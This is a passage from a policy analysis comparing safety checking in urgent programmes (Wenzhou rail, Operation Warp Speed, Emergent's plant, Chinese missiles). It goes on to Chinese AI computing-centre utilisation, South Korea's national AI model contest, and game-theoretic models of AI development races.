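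Safety checks became stricter immediately after the Wenzhou train crash. *Wenzhou train crash 'due to design failures'* (Xin, 2011) lists a two-month safety review that began the day after the crash and a cabinet decision of August 10 to lower train speeds. Claims Journal (2011) reported that month that inspectors went to 49 projects and 6,000 kilometres of line with the power to suspend trains and construction. The ministry's own review found nearly 170 problems with its high-speed trains, some of them in manufacturing quality, according to Knowledge at Wharton. The government already had the staff and authority to look for these problems before the crash.

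*The important revelation of "7·23" passenger train accident* (Sun, 2012), written by an engineer, lists tighter control over the development and approval of new railway products among the lessons of the crash. The government eventually tightened both, and in 2013 it abolished the railway ministry and separated the regulator from the company that runs the trains. Under the transport ministry's 2023 rules on railway equipment, the National Railway Administration supervises quality, and companies need a licence to make signal control software or equipment.

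### Building the factories early and keeping the trials

In May 2020 the US government started Operation Warp Speed, a partnership between its health and defence departments that aimed to produce 300 million doses of Covid-19 vaccine, with the first ready by January 2021. It had committed about $13 billion by the end of 2020. *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), a report by Congress's auditors at the Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes which steps the programme sped up and which it left unchanged.

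The largest change under Warp Speed was that the government took on much of the financial risk of large-scale production. Companies normally wait for trial results before paying for it, but this allowed them to start manufacturing while the trials were still running. If a factory costs $500 million and the vaccine has a 60 percent chance of working, building early wastes $200 million on average. That is a lot of money, but a failed vaccine would have been thrown away, and nobody would have had to receive a bad dose to justify the factory.

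Companies also changed the order of their scientific work:

- They overlapped the trial phases. One company that would normally take six months to review its second phase before starting the third took three weeks.
- At least half of the six companies began human trials before finishing some of their animal studies, relying on earlier vaccines of the same type or running the animal studies alongside.
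- One company skipped the search for the smallest effective dose and chose a dose likely to work, accepting that people might get more than they needed.

Warp Speed sped up testing as well as manufacturing, and these shortcuts carried some risk to volunteers. But all six companies still tested small groups of people before large ones, and each vaccine had to pass a large trial. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates vaccines, required results from that trial showing safety and effectiveness "in a clear and compelling manner" before it would allow emergency use. The two vaccines it authorised in December 2020 were about 95 percent effective in their trials, and the analyses included about two months of safety monitoring after the second dose. A full licence was to follow later, with more data.

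Warp Speed missed its production target. Companies had released 63.7 million doses by the end of January 2021. GAO blames shortages of factories, materials and trained staff, which also limited what China's chip drive could do with its sudden funding.

### The factory that wasn't ready

Warp Speed's worst failure came from the rushed choice of a factory, Emergent BioSolutions' Bayview plant in Baltimore. The Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis' *The Coronavirus Vaccine Manufacturing Failures of Emergent BioSolutions* (2022), a report by Democratic congressional staff, uses internal emails and audits to trace what went wrong there.

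On April 1, 2020, auditors from BARDA, a US agency that funds emergency medicines, found substantial evidence that Emergent's plant did not meet manufacturing standards. The FDA inspected it that month and found untrained employees and poor protection against mix-ups. On May 24 the government gave Emergent a $628 million contract anyway. On June 11 the FDA told the company that it did not consider the plant ready for commercial work. Emergent's head of manufacturing wrote privately that "room to improve" was "a huge understatement". Even so, Emergent signed contracts worth $656 million with Johnson & Johnson and AstraZeneca in July. The government added $30 million to its own contract, and production of AstraZeneca's vaccine began.

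AstraZeneca's staff later traced bacterial contamination at Emergent's plant partly to poor cleaning. In February 2021, just before an FDA visit, employees removed warning tags from containers with possible defects. An outside consultant wrote that they did this "to avoid drawing attention". The following month, Emergent told the government that it had contaminated Johnson & Johnson's vaccine with material from AstraZeneca's, and production stopped from April to July.

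According to the staff report, nearly 400 million doses' worth of vaccine had been destroyed or was due for destruction. In August 2022 the Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis (2022) added 135 million, bringing the total to 525 million. Emergent disputes the first figure and says it was open with the FDA (KFF Health News, *Emergent Factory Hid Vaccine Troubles From FDA, Congressional Report Finds*). A spokesman told Good Morning America that the company and Johnson & Johnson had themselves brought the contaminated batch to the FDA. That may be true, but it doesn't excuse the missing tags a month earlier. The committees could have had a partisan motive, since the other party's administration awarded the contract, but their strongest evidence is Emergent's own correspondence.

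The choice of Emergent was part of a wider pattern. A Reuters examination, summarised by Rappler, found that fewer than 20 percent of the companies with federal contracts for Covid products were experienced manufacturers whose American plants had a clean FDA record over the previous two years. An agency that needs factories within weeks will hire those with spare capacity, which seldom include the good ones.

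Bayview resembles Hongxin more than the rest of Warp Speed does. In both cases, inspectors found the problem and told the people in charge of the money, who paid it out anyway. The FDA had not prevented production at Bayview, but it was able to withhold the doses until it had reviewed them. It eventually released more than 180 million made before the shutdown. Cutter's lots had faced no such barrier in 1955.

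### Missiles that outsiders can't test

The last case has the heaviest penalties and the least evidence. In May 2026 a Chinese military court sentenced two former defence ministers, Wei Fenghe and Li Shangfu, to death with a two-year reprieve. According to JURIST's *China military court hands down suspended death sentence to former defense ministers*, the court convicted Wei of taking bribes and Li of both taking and offering them, but its statement gave no amounts. Wei had commanded the Rocket Force, which operates China's land-based missiles, and Li had run the department that buys the military's equipment.

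The claim that weapons were defective comes from press reports and does not appear in the published verdicts. In January 2024 Bloomberg, citing unnamed people familiar with American intelligence assessments, described missiles filled with water instead of fuel and silo lids that would not open properly. The water claim is hard to take literally for most of the force, because China's newer long-range missiles use solid fuel, which cannot be swapped for water. It might be true of older, liquid-fuelled missiles, or it might be a misunderstanding of a common Chinese expression, to "inject water", which means to pad a product or a figure.

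The claim about the lids is more plausible, but no outsider has published an inspection of them. China successfully fired a long-range missile into the Pacific in September 2024, but one launch of a missile that its crew had presumably prepared carefully is very weak evidence about the condition of hundreds of silos in the desert.

The bribery convictions show that a man responsible for buying weapons was taking money. But as with Lu Jun at the Big Fund, the authorities have not published who paid him or for what, so the convictions are not evidence that the weapons were bad.

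The purge itself may also have hurt the forces. JURIST, citing the International Institute for Strategic Studies, reports that the purge has left serious gaps in the command structure. It also cites a Pentagon report that counted at least 15 senior officers and defence executives dismissed in the second half of 2023. Engineers and officers who watched the purge have a strong reason to avoid bribes, but perhaps also a reason to keep quiet about a fault they approved.

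### Who could refuse the product

The table compares the programmes at the point when someone could still have stopped the work. It splits the polio and Covid vaccines into two stages each because the check changed between stages.

| Programme | Who could stop it | Independent of those who wanted it? | Could they test the product itself? | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberty ships | The federal agency that ordered them, and ship inspectors | The agency no, the inspectors partly | Yes, but the usual steel test missed brittleness in the cold | Cracked hulls; three ships broke in two |
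| Polio vaccine trial, 1954 | The charity's advisers | Partly; a government laboratory also tested | Yes, in three laboratories | Four weeks' delay, no excess paralysis |
| Polio vaccine release, 1955 | The Public Health Service | Yes, of the manufacturers | Yes, but it cleared most lots on paperwork | About 160 to 200 people paralysed, 10 dead |
| Signals at Wenzhou | The Ministry of Railways | No; it was also the buyer and operator | Yes, but it approved the unit too early | 40 dead |
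| Covid vaccine authorisation | The FDA | Mostly | Yes, through large trials | Vaccines about 95 percent effective |
| Covid vaccine production at Bayview | BARDA, the vaccine companies and the FDA | Only the FDA | Yes, and the FDA held back the output | Hundreds of millions of doses wasted |
| China's missiles | The military and the party | No | Presumably, but in secret | Unknown |

An independent official with a laboratory wasn't enough to ensure vaccine safety. The Public Health Service had both in April 1955 but still relied on the manufacturers' records, as the rules allowed. The FDA wasn't fully independent in 2020 either, because it belongs to the same health department that ran Warp Speed. But unlike the Public Health Service, it had published a standard that each vaccine had to meet with evidence from its own trial. An official who wanted to release a vaccine early would have had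 to break that standard in public.

The people best placed to see a fault often had little power to stop the work. Emergent's consultant, BARDA's auditors and the engineer on the test train all objected, but the work continued. In the 1954 polio trial, by contrast, a bad result went directly to advisers who could postpone the start.

### Are five famous cases enough?

Anyone who compiles a list like this already knows how each programme turned out. Official inquiries follow disasters, so a search for well-documented urgent programmes will find mostly disasters. There is no inquiry into a hurried programme that skipped its checks and got lucky.

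The raw pattern proves little. Excluding the missiles, and counting the Covid vaccines as one case and the polio vaccine as two, leaves five cases. In two of them, independent testers required good results from the product before release, and these are also the only two in which no faulty product is known to have caused a disaster. If testing made no difference and the two safe outcomes fell at random, the chance of this match would be one in ten. That would be weak evidence even if the cases had been chosen without knowledge of their outcomes, which they were not.

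The same programmes also provide evidence against the pattern. The other four polio manufacturers released their vaccine to nearly five million people under the same lax rules as Cutter. Investigators found at most a few suspicious cases among those recipients, all linked to Wyeth, so lax checking usually did no visible harm. China's high-speed rail network has grown enormously since 2011 without another collision like Wenzhou, though under the stricter rules. In the month after the crash, a Carnegie Endowment commentary (2011) warned that China's ambitions had outrun its ability to run such systems safely and that nuclear power might be next, but China's reactors have had no known serious accident since.

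The newness of the technology could explain much of the rest. Welded hulls, formaldehyde-treated vaccine and the LKD2-T1 were all new to the people who approved them. The Covid vaccine companies, by contrast, told GAO that their earlier work with the same types of vaccine had supported key steps. A rushed programme using familiar technology may be safer than a slower one using new technology. None of the five cases includes a non-urgent programme for comparison, so they can't show that urgent programmes fail more often than ordinary ones.

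Comparisons within a single programme are more reliable, because the technology, the people and most of the pressure stay the same. The best example is the polio vaccine. In 1954, children received vaccine that three laboratories had tested, and the tests caught live virus in time. A year later the government relied mostly on paperwork for the same type of vaccine, and live virus got through. The 1955 campaign also used more manufacturers and a new formula without the preservative, so testing was not the only change. But the 1954 tests had caught the same fault that later caused the paralysis, so the government knew what to look for and how to find it.

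The Covid programme allows a similar comparison. The government demanded trial evidence for its vaccines, which worked, but in the same months it ignored its own auditors' reports about Emergent's factory, which failed. Emergent's poor record before 2020 explains some of the difference, although the auditors had reported that record.

These comparisons also show how much time checking adds, which general arguments for speed tend to omit. The 1954 review added four weeks, and the 2020 safety monitoring added about two months. Warp Speed saved time elsewhere, by paying for factories early and shortening the wait between trial phases. That approach can work for a vaccine because a trial produces clear results within months, but not for a fab, where results come only after the machines are in place.

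## Is state-backed AI spending producing idle capacity or inflated claims?

State-backed AI programmes pay for computing centres, which are buildings full of specialised chips, and for the AI models that run on them. As with a fab, a government can finish paying for a computing centre before anyone has used it. Models are easier to judge because outsiders can test them within days of release.

Chinese local governments have built computing centres faster than customers have filled them. Most estimates put the share of capacity in use between 30 and 37 percent, although the industry ministry's figure is 71.4 percent. The best Chinese models are excellent, but companies led their development and paid for much of it themselves.

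### Building ahead of the customers

The data centre boom followed the launch of ChatGPT in late 2022. Asia Financial, citing MIT Technology Review, reports that developers announced more than 500 projects in China in 2023 and 2024. Local governments' partners included an MSG maker and a textile company. At first the owners could rent their chips to companies training models. From late 2024, customers increasingly wanted inference, the running of finished models. *中国算力过剩是个伪命题* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, explains that inference works best close to users, so a remote centre planned for training is often in the wrong place.

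Huxiu's *全国500座智算中心* (2026), citing the National Data Administration, reports that by June 2026 China had more than 500 AI computing centres in use and nearly 400 more planned or under construction. Dong'e, a county in Shandong, once planned a centre costing 1.5 billion yuan. Chen's *Backlash vs boom* (2026) reports a plan to spend 100 billion yuan on a computing park on a barren island in Shatian, a small coastal town in Guangdong. In early 2026 Nongshang Environment, a company at a computing centre in Guangzhou, announced that its shareholders had not paid in their capital, which was also Hongxin's earliest problem, and that its money had run out and all work had stopped.

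Huxiu blames the way officials show progress. Beijing wants China to be self-reliant in computing, but self-reliance is hard to display. A computing centre gives a city an investment total, a number of racks and an opening ceremony to show. The companies that might use the centre care about other things, such as how steadily the chips run and what it costs to produce a million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts this outcome because the funder rewards what it can count.

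Many cities also choose the same industries. Of China's 293 prefecture-level cities, 257 mention drones and other low-altitude aviation in their new five-year plans, 119 mention AI and 113 mention chips. A city can mention an industry without funding it, so these counts show ambition rather than spending. Still, the overlap helps explain why the planning agency's 2026 warning about robotics was so similar to its 2020 warning about chips.

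Local officials also have a financial motive. Caixin's commentary *For China's Local Governments, AI Won't Replace Real Estate* (2026) describes them using subsidies and special bonds to build computing centres in the hope of replacing the growth that property used to bring, a hope it calls a mirage.

### How much stands idle

Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing capacity reaches 2,185 EFLOPS* (2026) reports that, according to the industry ministry, the country's computing facilities had an overall utilisation rate of 71.4 percent, but it doesn't explain how the ministry measured this. (One EFLOPS is a billion billion calculations a second.) Huxiu's *警惕算力泡沫* (2026) collects much lower estimates.

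| Estimate | Who made it | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 71.4 percent | Industry ministry, mid-2026 | "Overall" use of all computing facilities, undefined |
| 36.8 percent | CAICT, a state research institute, for 2025 | 1.4 billion chip-hours used out of 3.8 billion available |
| About 30 percent | Research institute of the server maker Inspur | Average use of AI computing centres |
| Under 30 percent | Zhang Jin, a manager at Tencent Cloud | Share of the chips' rated output that customers get |
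| 90 to 95 percent | Leading computing platforms | Undefined |

Zhang calculates that a centre delivers 30 percent of its rated output because, on average, its chips carry half of a full load and work at 60 percent of their specified speed (0.5 × 0.6). Even a centre with a full load around the clock would score only 60 percent, so the 30 percent figure does not mean that 70 percent of the chips are idle, despite the article's headline. Zhang's employer sells computing capacity, which gives him a reason to describe other people's centres as inefficient.

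Honest reports of how heavily a data centre is used can differ widely depending on what is counted. One centre in western China, designed for about a thousand chips, had filled fewer than half its racks and was using less than 30 percent of its installed servers. An official could report nearly 50 percent by counting racks, or nearly 30 percent by counting the use of installed servers. Multiplying the two shows that the centre was doing less than 15 percent of the work it was designed to do, and it cost more than 30 million yuan a year to run. The ministry's 71.4 percent may count racks, and it probably includes ordinary data centres, so it could be accurate without contradicting the lower estimates.

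A JPMorgan report's estimate that up to 80 percent of China's data centres may be idle has the opposite fault. It also counts AI centres together with ordinary ones, as Huxiu's article on the supposed surplus points out. CAICT's figure is the most useful because CAICT states what it counts, though it uses chip-hours, which treat old and new chips alike.

China has idle chips and a chip shortage at the same time. Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, said almost no chips in the company's cloud servers were idle. Yicai Global's *China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say* (2026) quotes Zheng Zheng, a manager at a Shanghai network company, on the reasons for the mismatch: training needs large clusters while inference needs small ones, demand peaks at certain hours, and places with cheap power lack customers. Liang (2026), in *China faces AI compute divide as advanced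 capacity falls short*, also cites incompatible software and poor scheduling.

The empty centres might still fill up. China's daily token use rose from about 100 billion in early 2024 to more than 140 trillion in March 2026, and a government may reasonably build ahead of growth like that. But chips become outdated quickly. A centre that runs at 30 percent of capacity for two years and 80 percent for the next two averages 55 percent over four years. If newer chips make the centre's chips worthless after two years, which Huxiu's article on the bubble describes as possible, the average stays at 30 percent. The building and the power lines keep their value longer, so building the shell early wastes less than buying the chips early.

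Some local claims about capacity are also hard to take at face value. Huxiu reports that data-centre capacity in Ulanqab, a city in Inner Mongolia that has attracted many of the big technology companies, grew more than tenfold, from 1.2 gigawatts in 2025 to 12.5 in June 2026, but the first figure counts only centres online and the second also includes planned ones. In Zhejiang, local officials said a new centre in Jiashan county would process data faster than traditional American supercomputers. Its rating of 15,000 petaflops almost certainly counts the low-precision arithmetic that AI uses, whereas the usual supercomputer rankings count high-precision arithmetic, which is much slower on the same chip.

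### What planners and auditors have done

In early 2025, according to Malay Mail (2025), the planning agency assessed data centres nationwide, scrutinised projects planned after March 20 more closely, and barred local governments from taking part in small ones. A new project needed a customer's agreement to buy computing power and had to meet a minimum rate of use.

The purchase agreement is a good check because it comes before construction and officials can read it without knowing anything about chips. Chengdu could have used one with GlobalFoundries. The check can still fail if the customer is a sister company or another branch of the same government. The minimum rate is a weaker check while officials can choose between measures that differ by a factor of three. Zheng suggests a better test, the number of days between signing a contract and running the customer's first job steadily.

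Construction hasn't slowed. ServerNews' *Китай рассчитывает вчетверо увеличить вычислительные мощности для ИИ к 2030 году* (2026) reports that AI computing capacity grew 177 percent in the year to June 2026, and that Beijing wants to roughly quadruple it by 2030. In July 2026 the city of Qingyang broke ground on a 5.1 billion yuan centre designed for clusters of 100,000 chips. The ban on small projects may have encouraged localities to propose large ones, although the agency has since tightened its rules for those too.

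The national platform that monitors computing centres and sends them work may be a better source of information for Beijing. CGTN (2026) reports that by March 2026 the platform had connected about 1.37 million of the country's 1.88 million petaflops, or 73 percent. If it records how the chips are used, the central government no longer has to rely on what cities report.

Auditors have examined the bonds that fund many local projects, but have not looked at computing centres in particular. Local governments issue about 4.4 trillion yuan of new special bonds a year, and each project is supposed to repay its own bond. Yicai's *地方审计揭专项债资金闲置、收益不足等老问题* (2026) summarises the latest provincial audits. In Inner Mongolia, 431 of 876 completed projects earned far less than forecast, and local governments had to cover 4.69 billion yuan of interest. In Zhejiang, auditors found seven underused projects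 that had cost 1.17 billion yuan in bond money.

Part of the cause is the approval rule, which requires a project's expected revenue to reach about 1.3 times its principal and interest. A city that borrows 1 billion yuan for ten years at 2.73 percent, the average rate on these bonds, will owe 273 million in interest, so it must forecast about 1.65 billion in revenue. Wen Laicheng, a professor of public finance, told Yicai that fewer and fewer projects can meet the standard and that some localities exaggerate their revenue to get bonds. For a computing centre, the forecast would also have to include ten years of rental prices for chips that may be obsolete in two or three years.

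Special treasury bonds for national priorities are a second source of money. Hu Hengsong, who runs a securities firm, says in Yicai's *地方审计披露“两重”项目问题* (2026) that the state must hand out each year's money within that year, so it is often available before projects are ready. In Guangxi, five projects won funding before they had land or a preliminary design, and 199 million yuan then sat unused for more than a year. This is the clearest evidence in any of these audits that haste weakens checking, but it reveals little about AI spending. In Inner Mongolia, about 95 percent of the money went to traditional projects such as farmland and pipes.

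### Domestic chips

American export controls have pushed the builders of Chinese computing centres towards domestic processors. One new hall in western China was designed to hold 100,000 of them, but less than 20 percent of its racks were filled when Huxiu reported on it.

There aren't enough chips to fill such halls. The article estimates that SMIC's most advanced line can make about 2.6 million AI chips in 2026, while demand is at least 4.2 million, a shortfall of nearly 40 percent. It puts the line's capacity at 70,000 wafers a month, or about three AI chips per wafer, though a wafer has room for dozens of even the largest processors. Some processors combine several pieces of silicon, and phone chips probably take up part of the line. Low yield could explain the rest of the gap, but nobody outside SMIC can confirm that.

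Installed chips can also go unused because of software. Most engineers have learned to program AI chips with CUDA, a set of tools from the American company Nvidia. Huxiu's article on the supposed surplus says that most Chinese chips can run a model, but that moving existing work to them takes customers too much time. Training is even harder, because thousands of chips must work together for weeks without failing.

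Companies' spending supports this account. Southeast Asia has 290 data centres in operation, many of which serve Chinese companies, and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, has invested more than $2.1 billion in the Malaysian state of Johor alone. That companies rent chips abroad while data halls at home stand half empty suggests they find the domestic capacity inadequate. Still, export controls limit the number of good chips at home, and the companies would presumably use more domestic processors if SMIC could make them. The American rule that took effect in November 2026 targets Chinese companies' use of chips abroad.

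Domestic chips are improving. Alibaba says it has put more than 100,000 of its own Zhenwu processors into its public cloud. *China's chip push gains momentum* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, reports that the chip designer MetaX began mass-producing a processor in May that is made entirely by Chinese suppliers, and that Huawei has brought its next Ascend processor forward by three quarters, to early 2027. Huawei's date is still only a plan. Alibaba's figure is self-reported, but it is more convincing because the company also rents these chips to customers who can switch providers.

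### Could AI follow property as a source of corruption?

*From property boom to AI* (Sim, 2026) raises this risk in connection with Ma Xingrui, a former Politburo member who ran Shenzhen and then Guangdong province. The Communist Party expelled him on July 14, 2026, accusing him of letting relatives profit from his position and of taking bribes for help with business, project contracts and appointments. Caixin then traced a network of private developers, state-owned companies and financiers that had formed around him during the property boom.

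Computing centres involve many of the same decisions. Officials allocate land and cheap power, approve the project, hand out subsidies and often own part of the company that builds it. A building contract can conceal a bribe whether or not anybody uses the building. Zhao Weiguo's case showed that corruption can occur alongside a good memory plant. Buying chips creates another opportunity for corruption, because prices are hard to check when export controls drive buyers to middlemen.

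This is still a forecast. The allegations against Ma Xingrui do not mention AI. Computing centres may also be less tempting than property was. Land prices rose for years and left plenty of profit to share, while many of the centres lose money. But bribes from construction don't depend on that profit. Convictions over computing contracts, or audits showing that cities had paid well above market price for servers, would be evidence that the forecast was coming true.

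Speculation can also leave nobody feeling responsible for the result. ChinaTalk's *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* describes how Chinese commentators compare it to a children's game in which players pass a flower around until the drum stops. An investor who expects to sell a stake soon has more reason to praise the project than to inspect it.

### South Korea's search for a home-grown model

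South Korea has tried to check claims about state-backed AI in public. In June 2025 its government announced a contest to build a national model, and it later chose five teams and offered them chips, data and money for engineers. According to Finejin's *Korea's indigenous AI model project faces debate over use of open-source components*, the aim was to reach 95 percent of the performance of the world's leading models. Instead of adapting a foreign model, teams had to develop their own in Korea, from design through pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text.

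The first accusation came from a competitor, Ko Suk-hyun, who runs the startup Sionic AI. He claimed that Solar Open 100B, a model from the startup Upstage, was derived from a model by the Chinese company Zhipu AI. He had compared the two models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, in one type of layer called LayerNorm. KoreaTechDesk reports that he found a cosine similarity of 96.8 percent.

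Cosine similarity measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction. LayerNorm weights usually start at 1 and stay positive, so lists from unrelated models point in much the same direction. If each list varies by about 18 percent around a common average, and the lists are otherwise unrelated, their similarity is 1 / (1 + 0.18²), or about 97 percent. A Pearson correlation subtracts each list's average first, so the result for unrelated models would be about zero. Upstage ran a Pearson correlation and said it found no shared pattern.

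On January 2, 2026, Upstage held a public session and showed its training logs and checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. The model's errors had started high and fallen gradually, as they do when training begins from random weights. A copied model would have started with few errors. Upstage chose and supplied this evidence, but faking it consistently would be hard because an outsider can run each checkpoint and compare the result with the log. Ko apologised, according to Digital Today, and the ministry planned its own further check.

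Attention then moved to two larger companies, SK Telecom and Naver Cloud. SK Telecom was accused of using code from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and answered that the code only ran the finished model. Naver Cloud acknowledged using the vision encoder from Alibaba's Qwen model, the part that turns images into numbers. It had kept Alibaba's weights unchanged. Since Alibaba publishes those weights, anyone can compare them number by number, which is a far stronger test than Ko's.

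The science ministry announced its decision on January 15. The Asia Business Daily's *Naver's Unexpected Exit in First Evaluation* (2026) reports that only NC AI would have been eliminated on scores alone. The ministry also removed Naver, under a rule that teams using open components had to reset the weights and retrain them on their own data. Naver argued that it had its own encoder and had barely used Qwen's, but the ministry did not count this explanation because Naver sent it after the evaluation had begun. Evaluators also criticised Upstage and SK Telecom over outside components, but only deducted points.

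The check worked in that the ministry removed Naver, a famous national company, on a technical ground that outsiders could confirm. Hongxin's district never did anything comparable. But the ministry had not decided how much foreign material was too much, and it didn't promise to refine the rule until after it had removed Naver. In February it also changed the contest's original rules to admit an extra team, Motif Technologies.

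### A second round and a missing explanation

The ministry eliminated Motif in August, although its model scored higher than those of the other three Korean teams. Lee (2026), in *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*, reports that Motif 3 scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an independent measure of model performance, while the other teams scored between 31 and 37. Motif 3 ranked tenth in the world and first among models from outside the United States and China.

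The contest awarded 40 points for benchmarks, 35 for experts' opinions and 25 for users' opinions. The ministry published averages and ranges, but not individual teams' scores. The gaps between the best and worst teams were 4 points on benchmarks, 2.4 from experts and 5 from users. A team could lead by 4 points on benchmarks, lose up to 7.4 on the other two and finish last, so the result is possible. *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination* (Lee, 2026) reports Motif's objection that its 16-point lead over LG on the index shrank to about 4. That follows if the index, scored out of 100, supplied 25 of the contest's points, because 16 index points would then be worth 4.

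Nobody outside the ministry can check the experts' and users' scores. Motif asked how the experts had judged the models and whether users knew which company made each one, since knowing could favour a household name over a startup. The ministry said it had agreed the criteria with the companies in advance and was withholding the scores to avoid harming them. That protects the teams but also keeps them from finding scoring mistakes.

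It is reasonable to want a usable model, and benchmarks measure usefulness imperfectly. LG AI Research had the lowest index score of the four but impressed the judges with its reliability and risk management. However, the minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, admitted that a system designed a year and a half earlier might no longer suit a field that changes every three to six months.

The contest is also an example of milestone payments. The three surviving teams will get about 1,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips in the second half of 2026, up from about 768 in the first half, and the eliminated teams will get none of these. Funding parallel attempts lets the government credibly refuse to support a team, because it still has others. In this case, refusing meant losing the entrant with the best outside test result.

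### What outsiders can test in a model

Anyone with enough computing power can download an open-weight model, whose developer publishes its weights, and test it on questions the developer has never seen. Outsiders can therefore disprove a false claim about its abilities within days, whereas the false claims behind Hongxin and Hanxin lasted about three years. But a developer can train a model on the test questions, and a company that offers only an online service can change the model behind it. Good answers also don't show where a model came from, so Korea needed training logs and weight comparisons to check that.

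China's open-weight models have done well under outside scrutiny. DeepSeek's R1 drew worldwide attention in early 2025, and Zhipu's GLM-5 series and Moonshot's Kimi K3 followed in 2026. By late 2026 the strongest open-weight models in the world were Chinese, some months behind the best American systems. Thousands of outsiders have used the Chinese models, so their quality is much better established than how heavily a computing centre in Gansu is used.

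Direct state funding explains a modest part of this success. Huxiu writes that the government has been more active in computing centres and chips, while companies have led on models because state research institutes could not raise enough money or computing power, or organise themselves, to improve models fast enough. It puts planned investment in 2026 at more than 200 billion yuan for Alibaba, about 180 billion for Tencent and at least 300 billion for ByteDance. Together that is roughly twice the capital of the Big Fund's third phase, which will be spent over several years. Not all of the companies' spending goes on models, but the comparison shows that they are paying more than the state.

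Foreign technology explains another part. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office, accused Moonshot of training on the outputs of Anthropic's models and of obtaining servers with Nvidia's advanced GB300 chips. According to Huxiu's article, the first charge is ambiguous, but the use of overseas computing is an open secret in the industry.

These totals leave out some of the state's help. Ulanqab offers cheap electricity and strong official support, and its data centres serve companies that build leading models. Public universities trained many of the engineers. Nobody can say how good the models would be without that help, because no Chinese developer has worked without it. But China's best results came where customers could compare products and switch. Its emptiest buildings were in places where a local government both sponsored the projects and judged them.

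## Does urgency weaken the safety testing of state-backed AI?

Customers can compare the abilities of AI models and switch to a better one, but they can't easily tell whether a model might help a hacker or misread a target in battle. Finding out requires testing, which takes time. In theory, developers racing each other spend less time on it, and public money can make this effect worse or better depending on who receives it.

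The American military has demanded faster use of AI after cutting its main testing office, although nobody has confirmed that a defective weapon reached troops as a result. Meanwhile, the White House gained a way to hold back private companies' models. China has required checks on public AI services since 2023, but these mostly concern the content of answers.

### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of such a race. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety precautions, *s*, between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Only the winner's precautions affect the risk of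 disaster, because the other teams never finish.

Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A team with no enmity doesn't mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, 1.0 and 0.8, and enmity is 0.5, meaning each team values the other's success at half its own. Each team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the higher score wins. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.7, it scores 0.3. The follower can beat that by cutting its own safety to just under 0.5, which gives it nearly a 50 percent chance of a success worth 1. Letting the leader win is worth only 0.7 × 0.5, or 0.35, so the follower cuts. The leader can foresee this, so it lowers its safety to 0.4, where the follower has nothing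 to gain by cutting further. To win, the follower would have to go below 0.2, which is worth at most 0.2 to it, and letting the leader win is worth 0.4 × 0.5, also 0.2. The leader wins, and the chance of disaster is 60 percent.

In general, the winner's safety equals the gap in capability divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. A government that pays the follower to improve changes the gap:

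| Capability that public money adds to the follower | Gap between the teams | Winner's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 0.4 | 0.2, with the follower now ahead | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.7 | 0.5, with the follower far ahead | 1 | 0% |

A subsidy raises the risk if it makes the race closer and removes the risk if it is large enough to end the race. Giving the first 0.1 to the leader instead would lower the risk to 40 percent. Programmes meant to catch up, such as South Korea's contest for a national model, fall in the upper rows of the table unless they far exceed their aims.

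Governments can further raise the risk by treating a rival's success as a national defeat, which increases enmity. At an enmity of 1, the original gap of 0.2 gives an 80 percent chance of disaster. Governments can also add risk by creating a new competitor. If capabilities are random numbers between 0 and 1 and enmity is 0.5, the average risk is 42 percent with two teams and 53 percent with three.

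These percentages are not forecasts, because nobody can measure capability or enmity on such a scale. The model also assumes that public money buys only capability, but a government could pay for safety work instead.

One result complicates the case for more checking. With two teams whose capabilities are drawn at random in the same way, the risk is zero if neither team knows any capability, including its own, 56 percent if each knows only its own, and 42 percent if both know everything. The risk is lowest in the first case because neither team can tell that cutting corners would win. But this information is about how capable the teams are. The model leaves out the possibility of an inspector who could confirm how careful they were, which would give them a basis for an agreement.

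### Rivals that can respond to each other

Later work supports the pattern in the table. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models competitors that divide their spending between safety and performance. In its model, a large enough subsidy to one competitor can make a disaster as unlikely as the funder wishes. Subsidising the more productive competitor is often better than subsidising the others. Subsidising one that is only somewhat more safety-conscious than its rivals often makes things worse, so a government could do harm by backing the more responsible company.

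Closing the gap between rivals need not raise the risk if they can watch each other and adjust their speed. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms choose their speed at every moment, from a complete pause to full speed, while safety research advances at a fixed pace. Whenever the more advanced firm is ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

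Suppose two firms racing together each raise their profits by 10 percent a year, and safety research moves at half the firms' top speed. Firms that keep pace with safety research gain 5 percent a year without risk. If running ahead of it brings a constant risk of more than 5 percent a year, both firms would rather keep pace, though each might still be tempted to run ahead. Fudenberg and Koh find that firms always race when the risk is low, that either racing or restraint can last when it is intermediate, and that only restraint can last when it is high. In the restrained outcome, a leader may run some distance ahead of safety research while its rival is behind, but two tied firms pause together unless they are already far beyond it. Money that helps the follower catch up could then lower the risk.

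The two models differ mainly because the teams in *Racing to the Precipice* choose once and can't react. Reacting requires information, so if a firm can hide its latest system for a while, it can build a bigger lead before its rival responds, and restraint becomes harder to sustain.

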